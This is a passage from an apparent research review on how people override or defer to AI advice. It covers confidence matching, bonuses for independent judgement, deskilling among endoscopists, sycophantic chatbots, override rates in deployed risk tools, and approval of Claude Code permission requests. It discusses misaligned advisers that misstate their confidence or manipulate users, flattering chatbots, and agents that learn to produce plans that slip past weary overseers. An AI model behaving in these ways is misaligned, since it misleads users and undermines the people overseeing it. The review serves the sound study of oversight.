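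The researchers used the fourth group to test a change that a designer could make. Its members saw the same slanted cards as the poorly matched group, but the researchers adjusted the AI's figure according to how confident each person had said they were. This added only about 2 percentage points. The gain was about the same whether or not people had started with the best guess, though the evidence was much stronger for those who had. The adjustment seems to have slightly protected good first judgements as well as correcting bad ones.

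A later paper by Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, asks how quickly someone could learn when to trust the AI. With 4 levels of human confidence and 13 levels of AI confidence, there are 52 combinations, and in general a learner has to work out the best choice for each. If the two are perfectly matched, the learner needs only four cut-offs, one for each level of their own confidence. With *T* decisions, *H* levels of human confidence and *B* levels of AI confidence, the total loss from mistakes made while learning grows as follows:

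- Without a match, in the worst case, it grows at least in proportion to √(*H* × *B* × *T*).
- With a perfect match, it grows at most in proportion to √(*H* × *T* × log *T*), however many levels of confidence the AI can state.

The researchers tested this by running learning algorithms on data from the card game and from an older study of 471 people. Except on a task about incomes, algorithms that assumed a match learned faster than one that did not, even though the match was never perfect. The researchers recruited no new participants, so the result shows how fast learning could be rather than how fast people learn. The theory also assumes that the learner always finds out the right answer, but a bank that refuses a loan, for example, never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

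All this work assumes that the AI reports its confidence honestly. A misaligned adviser could state high confidence in its harmful recommendations and build a good record on the others. Matching could even help such an adviser, because matching requires information about how sure each person is, which the adviser could use to choose the confidence level most likely to change their mind.

### Paying people to think for themselves

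People may accept poor advice because checking it is not worth the trouble. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that this can be perfectly rational. Someone who is paid for correct answers and knows how accurate both they and the AI are should accept the AI's answer whenever:

P(AI is right) ≥ P(person is right) − effort / (reward + penalty)

Suppose that a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one earns nothing, and a person would give up 1 penny to avoid the effort of working out an answer. Someone who would be right 80% of the time alone should then accept any answer that is at least 63% likely to be right. A bonus for correct answers that people work out themselves can remove this incentive to accept advice less accurate than their own judgement. The bonus should equal the value of avoiding the effort divided by the person's chance of being right,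 which here is 1.25 pence.

In their experiment, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. They saw the AI's answer and its level of confidence, and either accepted the answer or chose one themselves. The three groups had different pay:

- The ordinary group earned 6 pence for any correct answer.
- The flat-bonus group earned 3 pence for a correct answer and another 3 if they had chosen it themselves.
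- The targeted-bonus group also earned 3 pence for a correct answer, with another 6 for choosing it themselves, but only on images where the AI's confidence was low.

| | Ordinary pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Images where the AI does better** | | | |
| AI's answer accepted outright | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| Final answer correct | 81% | 84% | 87% |
| **Images where people do better** | | | |
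| AI's answer accepted outright | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Final answer correct | 50% | 48% | 57% |

Both bonuses made people much less willing to accept the AI's answer outright, including on images where the AI was more accurate than they were. This did not lower accuracy on those images, perhaps because many people declined the AI's answer and then submitted the same one. People did this 45% of the time with the flat bonus, 32% with the targeted bonus, and 17% under ordinary pay. Some said they did it for the money. A log of their decisions would therefore have greatly overstated how often they thought independently.

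Overall accuracy was 64.3% with ordinary pay, 63.2% with the flat bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. Holstein and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for these differences, which is hard to reconcile with their size. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, and an effect that small in two groups of 60 people would normally give a p-value of about 0.6. Even the gain on images where people do better, from 50% to 57%, would give a p-value of about 0.17. The change in behaviour is far too large to be due to chance, but the improvement in decisions may not be real. The targeted bonus also made the work more demanding, and people who received it finished fewer images.

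The flat bonus could be used with any adviser, but it did not improve accuracy. The targeted bonus depended on the AI reporting its confidence honestly, so an adviser that claimed high confidence in its harmful recommendations would remove the reward for questioning them. An employer could base the bonus on something else, such as random audits, but would still need to know which decisions were right.

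### Judging before seeing the advice

Asking people to make their own judgment before they see the advice does not require the adviser's cooperation, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, found that designs that force people to think can reduce overreliance on AI. However, judging first did not help the physicians who classified heart sounds.

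In several other experiments, every participant judged first, but many still followed the AI's bad advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people without AI experience who started with the right answer switched to the AI's wrong one in 73% of cases when it came with a written explanation. People with AI experience did so in 37% of cases. They were also slightly less likely to take good advice, switching 47% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, compared with 51% for people without experience. Danry et al.'s participants also rated every statement before seeing the AI's verdict, and the verdict still changed their ratings.

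In these experiments, people who judged first could still be persuaded by bad advice. The experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show whether judging first reduced the harm. The initial judgement may be more useful to someone else, such as a supervisor who reviews every case in which the person changed their mind.

### Searching for evidence

People who doubt a recommendation can also look for evidence elsewhere. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave an initial probability, read an answer from GPT-4, and revised their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching online, without AI, before giving a final estimate. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and participants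 knew it was usually but not always right.

After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases, so the research helped somewhat, but they were right 74% of the time, no better than if they had accepted every answer. They therefore added nothing as a check on GPT-4, though they benefited from its advice, since most could not have done this well alone.

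The participants' comments suggest why. Many treated the failure to find a contradiction as support for the AI. Finding nothing supports the AI only to the extent that the search would have exposed a wrong answer. If a search exposes one in five wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one, finding nothing should raise confidence in a 75% reliable adviser's answer only to 79%. In specialised fields, a layperson's search may expose even fewer errors.

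Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. These did not help, and they seemed to make the earliest participants' results worse. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the truth. GPT-4 did not write unhelpful questions on purpose, but a misaligned adviser could, so research is a check on an adviser only if someone else decides what to look for.

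Questioning the adviser directly may not work much better. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed conversations from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using a chatbot outperformed both people and chatbots working alone. On factual questions, participants who ended up right had exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot than those who ended up wrong, an average of 4.5 compared with 5.6. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so this does not show that questioning does harm. But participants could have achieved the good results by answering what they knew and deferring to the chatbot on everything else, which would not protect people from bad advice on subjects they know little about.

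### Outside checks

A separate system can examine the advice and warn the person about it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment in which an adviser has a hidden incentive and instructions to manipulate participants. One group talks to it through an ordinary chat window, while the other also sees annotations that point out its manipulative tactics. Participants rate the advice and say whether they plan to act on it, then answer again after learning the adviser's real goal. The second set of answers serves as a benchmark for how far people would discount the advice if they knew that goal.

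Both groups talk to the same manipulative adviser, so the experiment cannot measure how much good advice the annotations would lead people to reject. A tool that flagged harmless phrases in honest advice might do considerable damage. A search for tactics also cannot catch all bad advice. The adviser in Sabour and colleagues' experiment did not need special influence tactics, and the agent that swayed the farming analysts argued honestly for one side. To catch advice like that, an outside checker would have to know enough about the decision to notice what was missing.

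## Studies of judgement after repeated use of AI

Most of the experiments described so far lasted an hour or two, and participants had formed their judgement largely without the AI. Someone who takes its advice every working day for months may not keep that judgement. They may lose skill through lack of practice, and with it the ability to recognise bad advice. They may come to trust the AI so much that they stop looking for bad advice. Or their wishes may change, so that they welcome advice they would once have refused.

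The evidence on skill is the strongest because hospitals record what doctors find. Most of the evidence on trust and wishes comes from self-reports.

### Doctors who work with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish clinics introduced AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen in late 2021, but switched it on only on certain days. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of procedures in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence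 interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This observational study compared two periods, so something other than the AI may have changed between autumn and winter. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after adjustment for such differences and 27% lower before it, so the patients' age and sex don't explain the drop. But the clinics hadn't recorded the reason for the examination in more than a third of cases, so other differences could have gone unnoticed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

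It is also unclear how much the drop mattered to patients. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, as before (0.063 per procedure, compared with 0.062).

In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may be reallocating their skill. When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to other things. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend regular periods of work with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it.

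In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite eye-tracking research in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance with AI assistance. They infer that doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching. If so, doctors can override the software when it marks something falsely, but not when it misses a growth, because there is no mark to reject.

Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not settle the matter. They also pointed out that trials of the software compare assisted with unassisted procedures, often by the same doctors, so if using AI weakens unassisted work, the AI will look better than it is. Suppose the Polish doctors had found adenomas in 28.4% of their assisted procedures. A trial run after their hospitals adopted AI would have credited it with a gain of 6 points, although the doctors had once reached the same rate without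 it.

### Doctors whose AI was taken away

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had the AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. They counted the procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

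| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' odds of finding such a polyp were 7% lower at the end than at the start, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. This estimate adjusts for differences between the doctors but not between their patients. The interval makes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 31% unlikely. But the Polish interval runs from 11% to 47% lower, so a smaller fall would fit both studies.

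The studies also differed in their conditions and measures. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the AI. The Norwegian study's measure leaves out small polyps, which may be the ones that doctors start to miss. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The Polish conditions are closer to those of an override, because people who override an adviser are still using it.

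The evidence is less clear for beginners. The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists were gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a 2026 meta-analysis, covers randomised trials that measured detection only while the AI was on, so none tested whether trainees could later manage without it.

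### Following advice in daily life

Outside medicine, researchers have mostly had to ask people what they did with the advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to the chatbot GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the control group, who had been given advice about hobbies. More than 60% reported following the advice even when it was about something serious or hard to reverse.

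These figures depend on people's memory and honesty, and someone who took one small step might count that as following the advice. Cheung's donation experiment also gives some reason for caution, because real money was at stake and advice made no measurable difference.

Nearly all the advice was also harmless. A filter replaced any message that looked dangerous, and without it only 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen one. Participants reported turning down advice roughly a quarter of the time, but because that advice was mostly acceptable, the trial does not show how often they would turn down harmful advice.

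The advice also didn't make people measurably happier. People who discussed a problem felt slightly worse just after the conversation than people who discussed hobbies, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. Every group talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. But if following an adviser brings little benefit, even a small share of harmful advice could leave people worse off than if they had never asked.

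### Trust that grows with use

Luettgau and colleagues studied a single conversation per participant. They found that experienced chatbot users were more likely to report following the advice, but this may be because people who trust chatbots use them more. To see whether trust grows with use, researchers have to track the same people over time.

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 participants talked to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. One group's chatbot drew on summaries of earlier conversations. Another group's drew on a long questionnaire participants had filled in beforehand. The third group's chatbot had no information about them.

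Repeated use affected trust more than personalisation did. In all three groups, participants came to feel closer to the chatbot and to rate it more competent and useful. Each rating rose by about 0.6 points between the first day and the last. Participants also became more willing to act on its advice. Those with a personalised chatbot were less willing at first, perhaps because it seemed presumptuous, but the questionnaire group had made up about half of the difference by the fifth day.

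All of these are self-reported ratings, and growing trust is not necessarily a mistake. It is reasonable to trust a chatbot somewhat more after five days of sensible advice. But repeated use would weaken human override if it also made people worse at spotting bad suggestions. To test how well participants spotted them, the researchers asked them after the last conversation to think of unusual uses for a household object, with suggestions from the AI, some of which were impossible. They believed that their bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers. The groups with personalised chatbots accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the third group did. Everyone took the test only once, at the end, so it can't show whether five days of advice had made them less careful.

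### A taste for agreement

An adviser can also avoid rejection by recommending what people already want to do. Researchers call AI that does this sycophantic. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports on a study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues, who found that chatbots tended to side with users even when the users described harmful or illegal behaviour.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested the effect over three weeks. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about situations in which they were considering something of doubtful wisdom, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with the neutral group, people with the flattering chatbot:

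- reported stronger intentions to act on its advice;
- came closer to being as willing to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale;
- were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with them.

These effects are small, and all were measured by self-report. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful.

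Flattery's effect on how people judge a situation is less certain. Ibrahim and colleagues cite Cheng's finding that a single flattering conversation made people less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. But in an additional experiment they ran with 1,099 people, a flattering chatbot did not lead people to blame the other person more than a neutral one did. The choice of comparison chatbot may matter, because one that pushes back could make people more self-critical than they would otherwise be.

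Akbulut and colleagues found that after five days, participants thought it more acceptable to seek advice, care and friendship from chatbots. Participants in two of the three groups had also become less comfortable asking other people for advice; the exception was the group whose chatbot used the questionnaire. The study had no group that went without a chatbot, so the researchers could not establish that the conversations caused these changes.

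These studies suggest that people may come to prefer an adviser who agrees with them and consult friends less readily. That would weaken human override as a safeguard even if people's own judgement stayed intact, because a friend who has never seen the AI's advice is one of the few independent checks on it. The studies don't show that AI advice changes people's deeper values.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

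Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper, argue that supervising AI damages the abilities that supervision needs. They are concerned with agents, systems that carry out many steps by themselves and ask a person to approve some of them. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Requests for approval come so often that people stop reading them closely.
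2. Because the agent does the work, people lose practice and lose track of what is happening.
3. They then approve more bad plans, since they are less able to judge them.
4. If developers treat approval as a sign of success when they train the next version, it learns to produce confident plans that are easy to skim. People approve these even more readily.

The last step would matter most for misalignment, because a system could learn to get past its overseers without anyone intending it. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and cite no measurements of it.

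The paper's evidence for the earlier steps is mixed. For loss of skill, it relies on the Polish study and does not cite the Norwegian trial. It also cites an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker brain connectivity, but that does not measure whether they would catch an error. The claim about attention has more direct support from research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The evidence that supervising agents is a strain comes partly from self-reports, including a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post. None of the evidence the paper describes follows people who supervise agents for months and counts the errors they miss, so "oversight degrades the overseer" is plausible but still a hypothesis.

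Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to AI as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to keep up with. By that reasoning, the objection is stronger for systems that only advise.

Several of their proposals would also supply the missing evidence. An employer could plant known errors in an agent's output and record how many the overseer catches, much as airports insert images of threats into baggage X-rays. This is more informative than tracking whether people disagree with the agent less over time, which they also suggest. Disagreements could become less frequent because the overseer is tired or because the agent has improved, whereas missing a planted error is always the overseer's mistake.

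### One model, many users

Organisations often guard against individual lapses by adding reviewers. This works well if the reviewers make different mistakes. People who have used the same model for months may have absorbed the same assumptions from it and so make the same mistakes.

Take the discriminating person from the worked example, who rejects 60% of harmful advice and 20% of good advice, and add more reviewers like them. Any one of them can block a recommendation. If their mistakes are independent, three reviewers all miss a harmful recommendation only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the time. Now suppose instead that 30% of harmful recommendations convince everyone who uses the model, and that each reviewer independently misses one in seven of the rest. Each still rejects 60% of harmful advice, so a test of any one reviewer would show no difference. Together they do much worse:

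| Reviewers | Harmful advice accepted, independent mistakes | Harmful advice accepted, shared blind spot | Result per case, independent mistakes | Result per case, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | +0.32 | +0.32 |
| 2 | 16% | 31% | +0.42 | +0.26 |
| 3 | 6% | 30% | +0.40 | +0.16 |
| 5 | 1% | 30% | +0.28 | −0.01 |

If reviewers share a blind spot, adding more of them cannot reduce the share of harmful advice accepted below 30%. Each extra reviewer still blocks some good advice (independently of the others, in this example), so a second reviewer makes the result worse, and with five it is slightly below zero. The 30% is invented, and the studies above do not measure the real figure, but the farming analysts' agent had consistent defaults, which suggests that people who defer to one model would tend to make the same mistakes.

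Shared mistakes matter even when each person handles their own cases. Suppose 1,000 doctors each have a 1% chance of adopting a harmful practice. If they decide independently, about ten will adopt it, and the other 990 could notice the harm. If they all follow one model that has a 1% chance of recommending it, the average is still ten, but either nobody adopts the practice or all 1,000 do. In reactions to the Polish study collected by the Science Media Centre, one expert raised this worry, saying that a biased AI left unsupervised could make its mistakes "at a massive scale".

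A reviewer who has not seen the AI's recommendation in a case cannot be swayed by it. But if the Polish result is right, hiding the recommendation may not be enough, because those doctors did worse on days when the software was off. A fully independent reviewer might have to be someone who seldom uses the model, and such people will become harder to find as more of a profession adopts it.

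## How often people override deployed systems, and with what effect

Researchers in a laboratory know which recommendations are bad, but an organisation that uses an AI system at work usually does not. It can easily measure its override rate, the share of all recommendations that staff reject.

### What an override rate can mean

The override rate counts rejections of both good and bad advice. If 5% of a system's recommendations are bad, staff who reject exactly those have the same override rate as staff who reject 5% of all recommendations at random, but the second group accepts about 95% of the bad ones. A low rate can mean that the advice is good or that nobody is checking it.

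It is hard to tell how often police override VioGén, a system run by Spain's Interior Ministry that estimates the risk of further violence against women who have reported a partner or former partner. The score affects a woman's protection, which ranges from an occasional discreet check to an alarm button. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit that relied on reverse engineering, reports that officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases and concludes that the decision is being left to an algorithm. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes the same figure to a 2014 study, and The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) notes that the audit had limited data. The figure also describes an older version of the system. Spain introduced VioGén-2 in October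 2024 and new operating rules in July 2025, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory.

Even for the old version, the 95% does not prove that officers deferred too much. Judging from these accounts, they could raise a score but not lower it, so they had to keep any score that was right or too high. If the tool understated the risk in 5% of cases, officers might have caught all of them or none. To find out, someone would have to compare outcomes for women whose scores officers raised with outcomes for women whose low scores they kept, allowing for the extra protection that a higher score brings.

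The rate can also change because the system changes. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains people it may deport, uses software that recommends whether to hold or release them. According to Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, officers overrode nearly 22% of its decisions in the first year, and changes to the algorithm in 2014 brought this down to 7.6%. Hausman (2025) found in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* that ICE officers rejected well over half of the tool's recommendations to release someone and almost none of its recommendations to detain. The agency could therefore lower the override rate by having the tool recommend detention more often, so the drop does not show that the recommendations had become more accurate.

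### Finding something to compare with

Records of a deployed system rarely show what would have happened if the system had decided alone, or if people had decided without it. Sometimes they also lack the outcome needed to judge the actual decision. When a court detains a defendant before trial, for example, no one learns whether he would have appeared. Researchers also cannot ethically give wrong scores to people deciding real child abuse cases, so they depend on natural experiments, in which a fault, a rule change or the random allocation of cases provides the comparison.

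In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied Kentucky bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences judges face for their decisions, presumably because a judge who releases a defendant on official advice is blamed less if the release goes wrong.

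On 5 June 2017, ICE changed its software so that it could no longer recommend release. The tool could still refer cases to a supervisor, but it did so two thirds less often, and it now recommended detention in more than 90% of cases. Releases fell by half, from around 10% of decisions to around 5%, whereas they would have stayed about the same if officers had been judging each case for themselves. Officers became only slightly more willing to reject a recommendation to detain, and when they did, supervisors overruled them more often than before.

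This is close to what would happen if an adviser's aims changed overnight. The people affected were similar to those of the week before, but the recommendations now served a policy of detaining more of them. However, the officers may not have been deceived, since they answer to the agency that changed the software and may have taken the change as an instruction. Hausman suggests that their lack of independence could explain why they almost never rejected a recommendation to detain, whereas judges setting bail often do. The study also cannot separate the effect of the new recommendations from the effect of changes to the flight-risk scores that officers saw.

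### A hotline that received wrong scores

The best evidence that overriding can work comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate calls about possible abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from hundreds of items in public records. If the score for the risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

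For some time, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so the displayed score was sometimes wrong, though usually not by much. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with what workers had done up to December 2017. They excluded calls the county was legally required to investigate, leaving 11,802 cases.

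Workers investigated 66% of the cases that the screen labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled that way by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. The results of the investigations supported these decisions, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

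These figures suggest that workers rejected the mandatory label more often when it was wrong than when it was correct. They rejected it in 43% of the cases where it was wrong. They investigated about 71% of the cases that deserved the label, at much the same rate whatever score the screen showed, which suggests that they rejected about 29% of correct labels. The physicians who heard an AI misjudge heart sounds distinguished good advice from bad more sharply. But dropping a case with a correct label was not always a mistake, since the county considers more than risk when it decides which cases to investigate.

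Workers may have done this without noticing that any score was wrong. Someone who listened to the call, read the records and paid little attention to the score would produce much the same pattern. Working this way protects individual children but, as with the heart sounds, gives nobody a reason to report the fault.

Before the tool was introduced, workers investigated 58% of the cases that would have earned the mandatory label. The rise to 71% shows that the tool changed their decisions, yet the rate was just as high in cases where the tool had displayed a low score. The recalculation may partly explain this, because it used records that staff had updated since the call. If an investigation added damaging information to a family's file, the original score would later look too low because a worker had chosen to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such updates affected scores much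 less than the fault did.

The period before the tool was introduced gives a rough baseline for unassisted decisions. After its introduction, the share of calls that led to an investigation stayed at around 45%, but the share of investigations in which social workers neither opened a new case nor linked the family to an existing one fell from 63% to 56%. Unless something else changed at the same time, workers chose which calls to investigate somewhat better with a partly broken tool they could overrule than they had without it.

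### Judges who overrule a working tool

Bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city did much worse. A tool there estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) analysed 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020. The judges rejected 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

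A simple count of what released defendants did would be misleading, since a lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one of equal skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore held leniency fixed:

1. They took the share of defendants that a judge released, say 83%.
2. They worked out which 83% the tool would have released, starting with the lowest risk scores.
3. They compared misconduct in the two groups. A judge who overrode the tool only because she preferred a different release rate would match it exactly. A judge with better information would beat it.

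The third step is difficult because some people whom the tool would have released were in jail, so no one could observe how they would have behaved if released. The court assigns judges to cases more or less at random, so each judge sees similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their cases show how that whole group behaves. Where no judge was lenient enough, the researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate what would happen if everyone in the group were released.

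The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with following the tool at the same release rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides no better than random. These are shares of judges, not overrides, so a judge with a poor average may still have made some good overrides. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the later version, published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

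Skilled and less skilled judges overrode the tool about equally often, so override rates alone could not identify the skilled ones. Both groups overrode it at similar risk levels and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They also had similar experience, although the skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The groups differed in how they used information that the tool lacked. In a survey, the skilled judges said they gave weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the less skilled judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. In court data, the less skilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

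In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that public pressure changed how often judges overrode recommendations, though misconduct barely changed. Judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to their usual rate. A high override rate may still be a warning sign in other settings. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse recruits.

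The findings on judges and hotline workers do not contradict each other, because the two studies examined different situations. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied how hotline workers responded to a malfunctioning tool, while Angelova and colleagues compared judges' decisions with automated use of a tool that was working as designed. The hotline workers might also have done worse than a correctly calculated score, but nobody tested this. An organisation that does not know whether its adviser is faulty can allow overrides as protection against failure, but may get worse results when the tool works. The judges' overrides added 2.4 points of misconduct compared with automation. Nobody has measured how much misconduct they would have prevented if the tool had failed.

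### Recruiters and a skewed shortlist

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) report figures for recruiting by AI alone, by people alone and by several combinations of the two. They analysed 58,765 vacancies handled over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, software recommends 100 candidates from a database of CVs. Recruiters can choose from this list, search the database themselves, or do both, and they then contact about 23 people.

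The study measures fairness as the chance that a woman with a CV online is selected, divided by the same chance for a man. If recruiters contact 10 of every 1,000 men and 8 of every 1,000 women, the ratio is 0.8. A ratio of 1 is parity, and anything lower means women are underrepresented.

| How candidates were chosen | Ratio |
|---|---|
| AI alone (its top recommendations, as if contacted automatically) | 0.699 |
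| Recruiters choosing among the AI's recommendations | 0.791 |
| Recruiters searching by hand, having skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
| Recruiters searching by hand after looking at the recommendations | 0.876 |
| Everyone contacted when recruiters used the recommendations | 0.854 |

Recruiters who chose among the AI's recommendations produced a more equal list than the AI did, but a less equal one than recruiters who ignored it. The gap between the two groups of recruiters is small, at 0.022, and the margins of error published with their figures are nearly as large, at 0.019 and 0.017.

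The full process had a ratio of 0.854, against 0.813 for manual search, and Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together are more than the sum of their parts. However, the recruiters decided when to look at the recommendations, partly according to the industry and the difficulty of the vacancy. The AI's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 for the vacancies where recruiters looked at them. The ratio for all vacancies was 0.699, so it must have been about 0.68 for those where recruiters skipped the recommendations. Compared with the AI's list for the same vacancies, recruiters improved the ratio by about 0.14 when they used the recommendations and 0.13 when they did not. Most of the apparent benefit of combining the two may therefore come from which vacancies recruiters chose to use the recommendations for.

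The ratio for searches made after looking at the list may be high partly because the AI has already put forward many of the suitable men, leaving women as a larger share of the remaining candidates.

The recruiters corrected a bias toward men that they could not see, because Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender. The AI may have learned this bias from an earlier period, when recruiters did see names and photos. Among the AI's recommendations, the ratio rose with the attention candidates received, from 0.650 for those who appeared on a recruiter's screen to 0.743 for those whose CV the recruiter opened and 0.791 for those the recruiter contacted. By reading more closely, recruiters may have found good candidates whom the software had ranked too low, more of them women.

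The ratio compares all women and men in the database, whatever their occupation, so it does not show whether equally qualified candidates had equal chances. It also varies widely between fields. Within their own field, women were underrepresented among the electricians whom recruiters contacted (0.59) and even among the nurses and midwives (0.87), but overrepresented among the hairdressers (3.19). Jobindex doesn't know who got the jobs, but candidates sent no fewer replies expressing interest when the lists were more equal.

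### Approving what an AI agent proposes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of permission requests from Claude Code, the agent that the farming analysts used. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Like VioGén's 95%, these rates don't show on their own whether people reject the requests they should. Most requests are for routine commands, so a user who rejected only dangerous ones might well approve more than 97%.

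For a coding study, however, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the difference, but testers who approve everything quickly also get through more requests. The testers were working in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and developers may take more care with their own files.

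Anthropic ran an automated reviewer on the same 1,053 commands. The reviewer missed 116 of them, and the testers caught only six of those (5%), compared with 15% of the commands the reviewer blocked. The testers therefore did worse on the commands where a backup was most needed, presumably because the commands the reviewer missed also looked harmless to people. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making automated review the default, so it had an interest in the comparison, but the testers' low catch rate does not depend on how well the reviewer performed.

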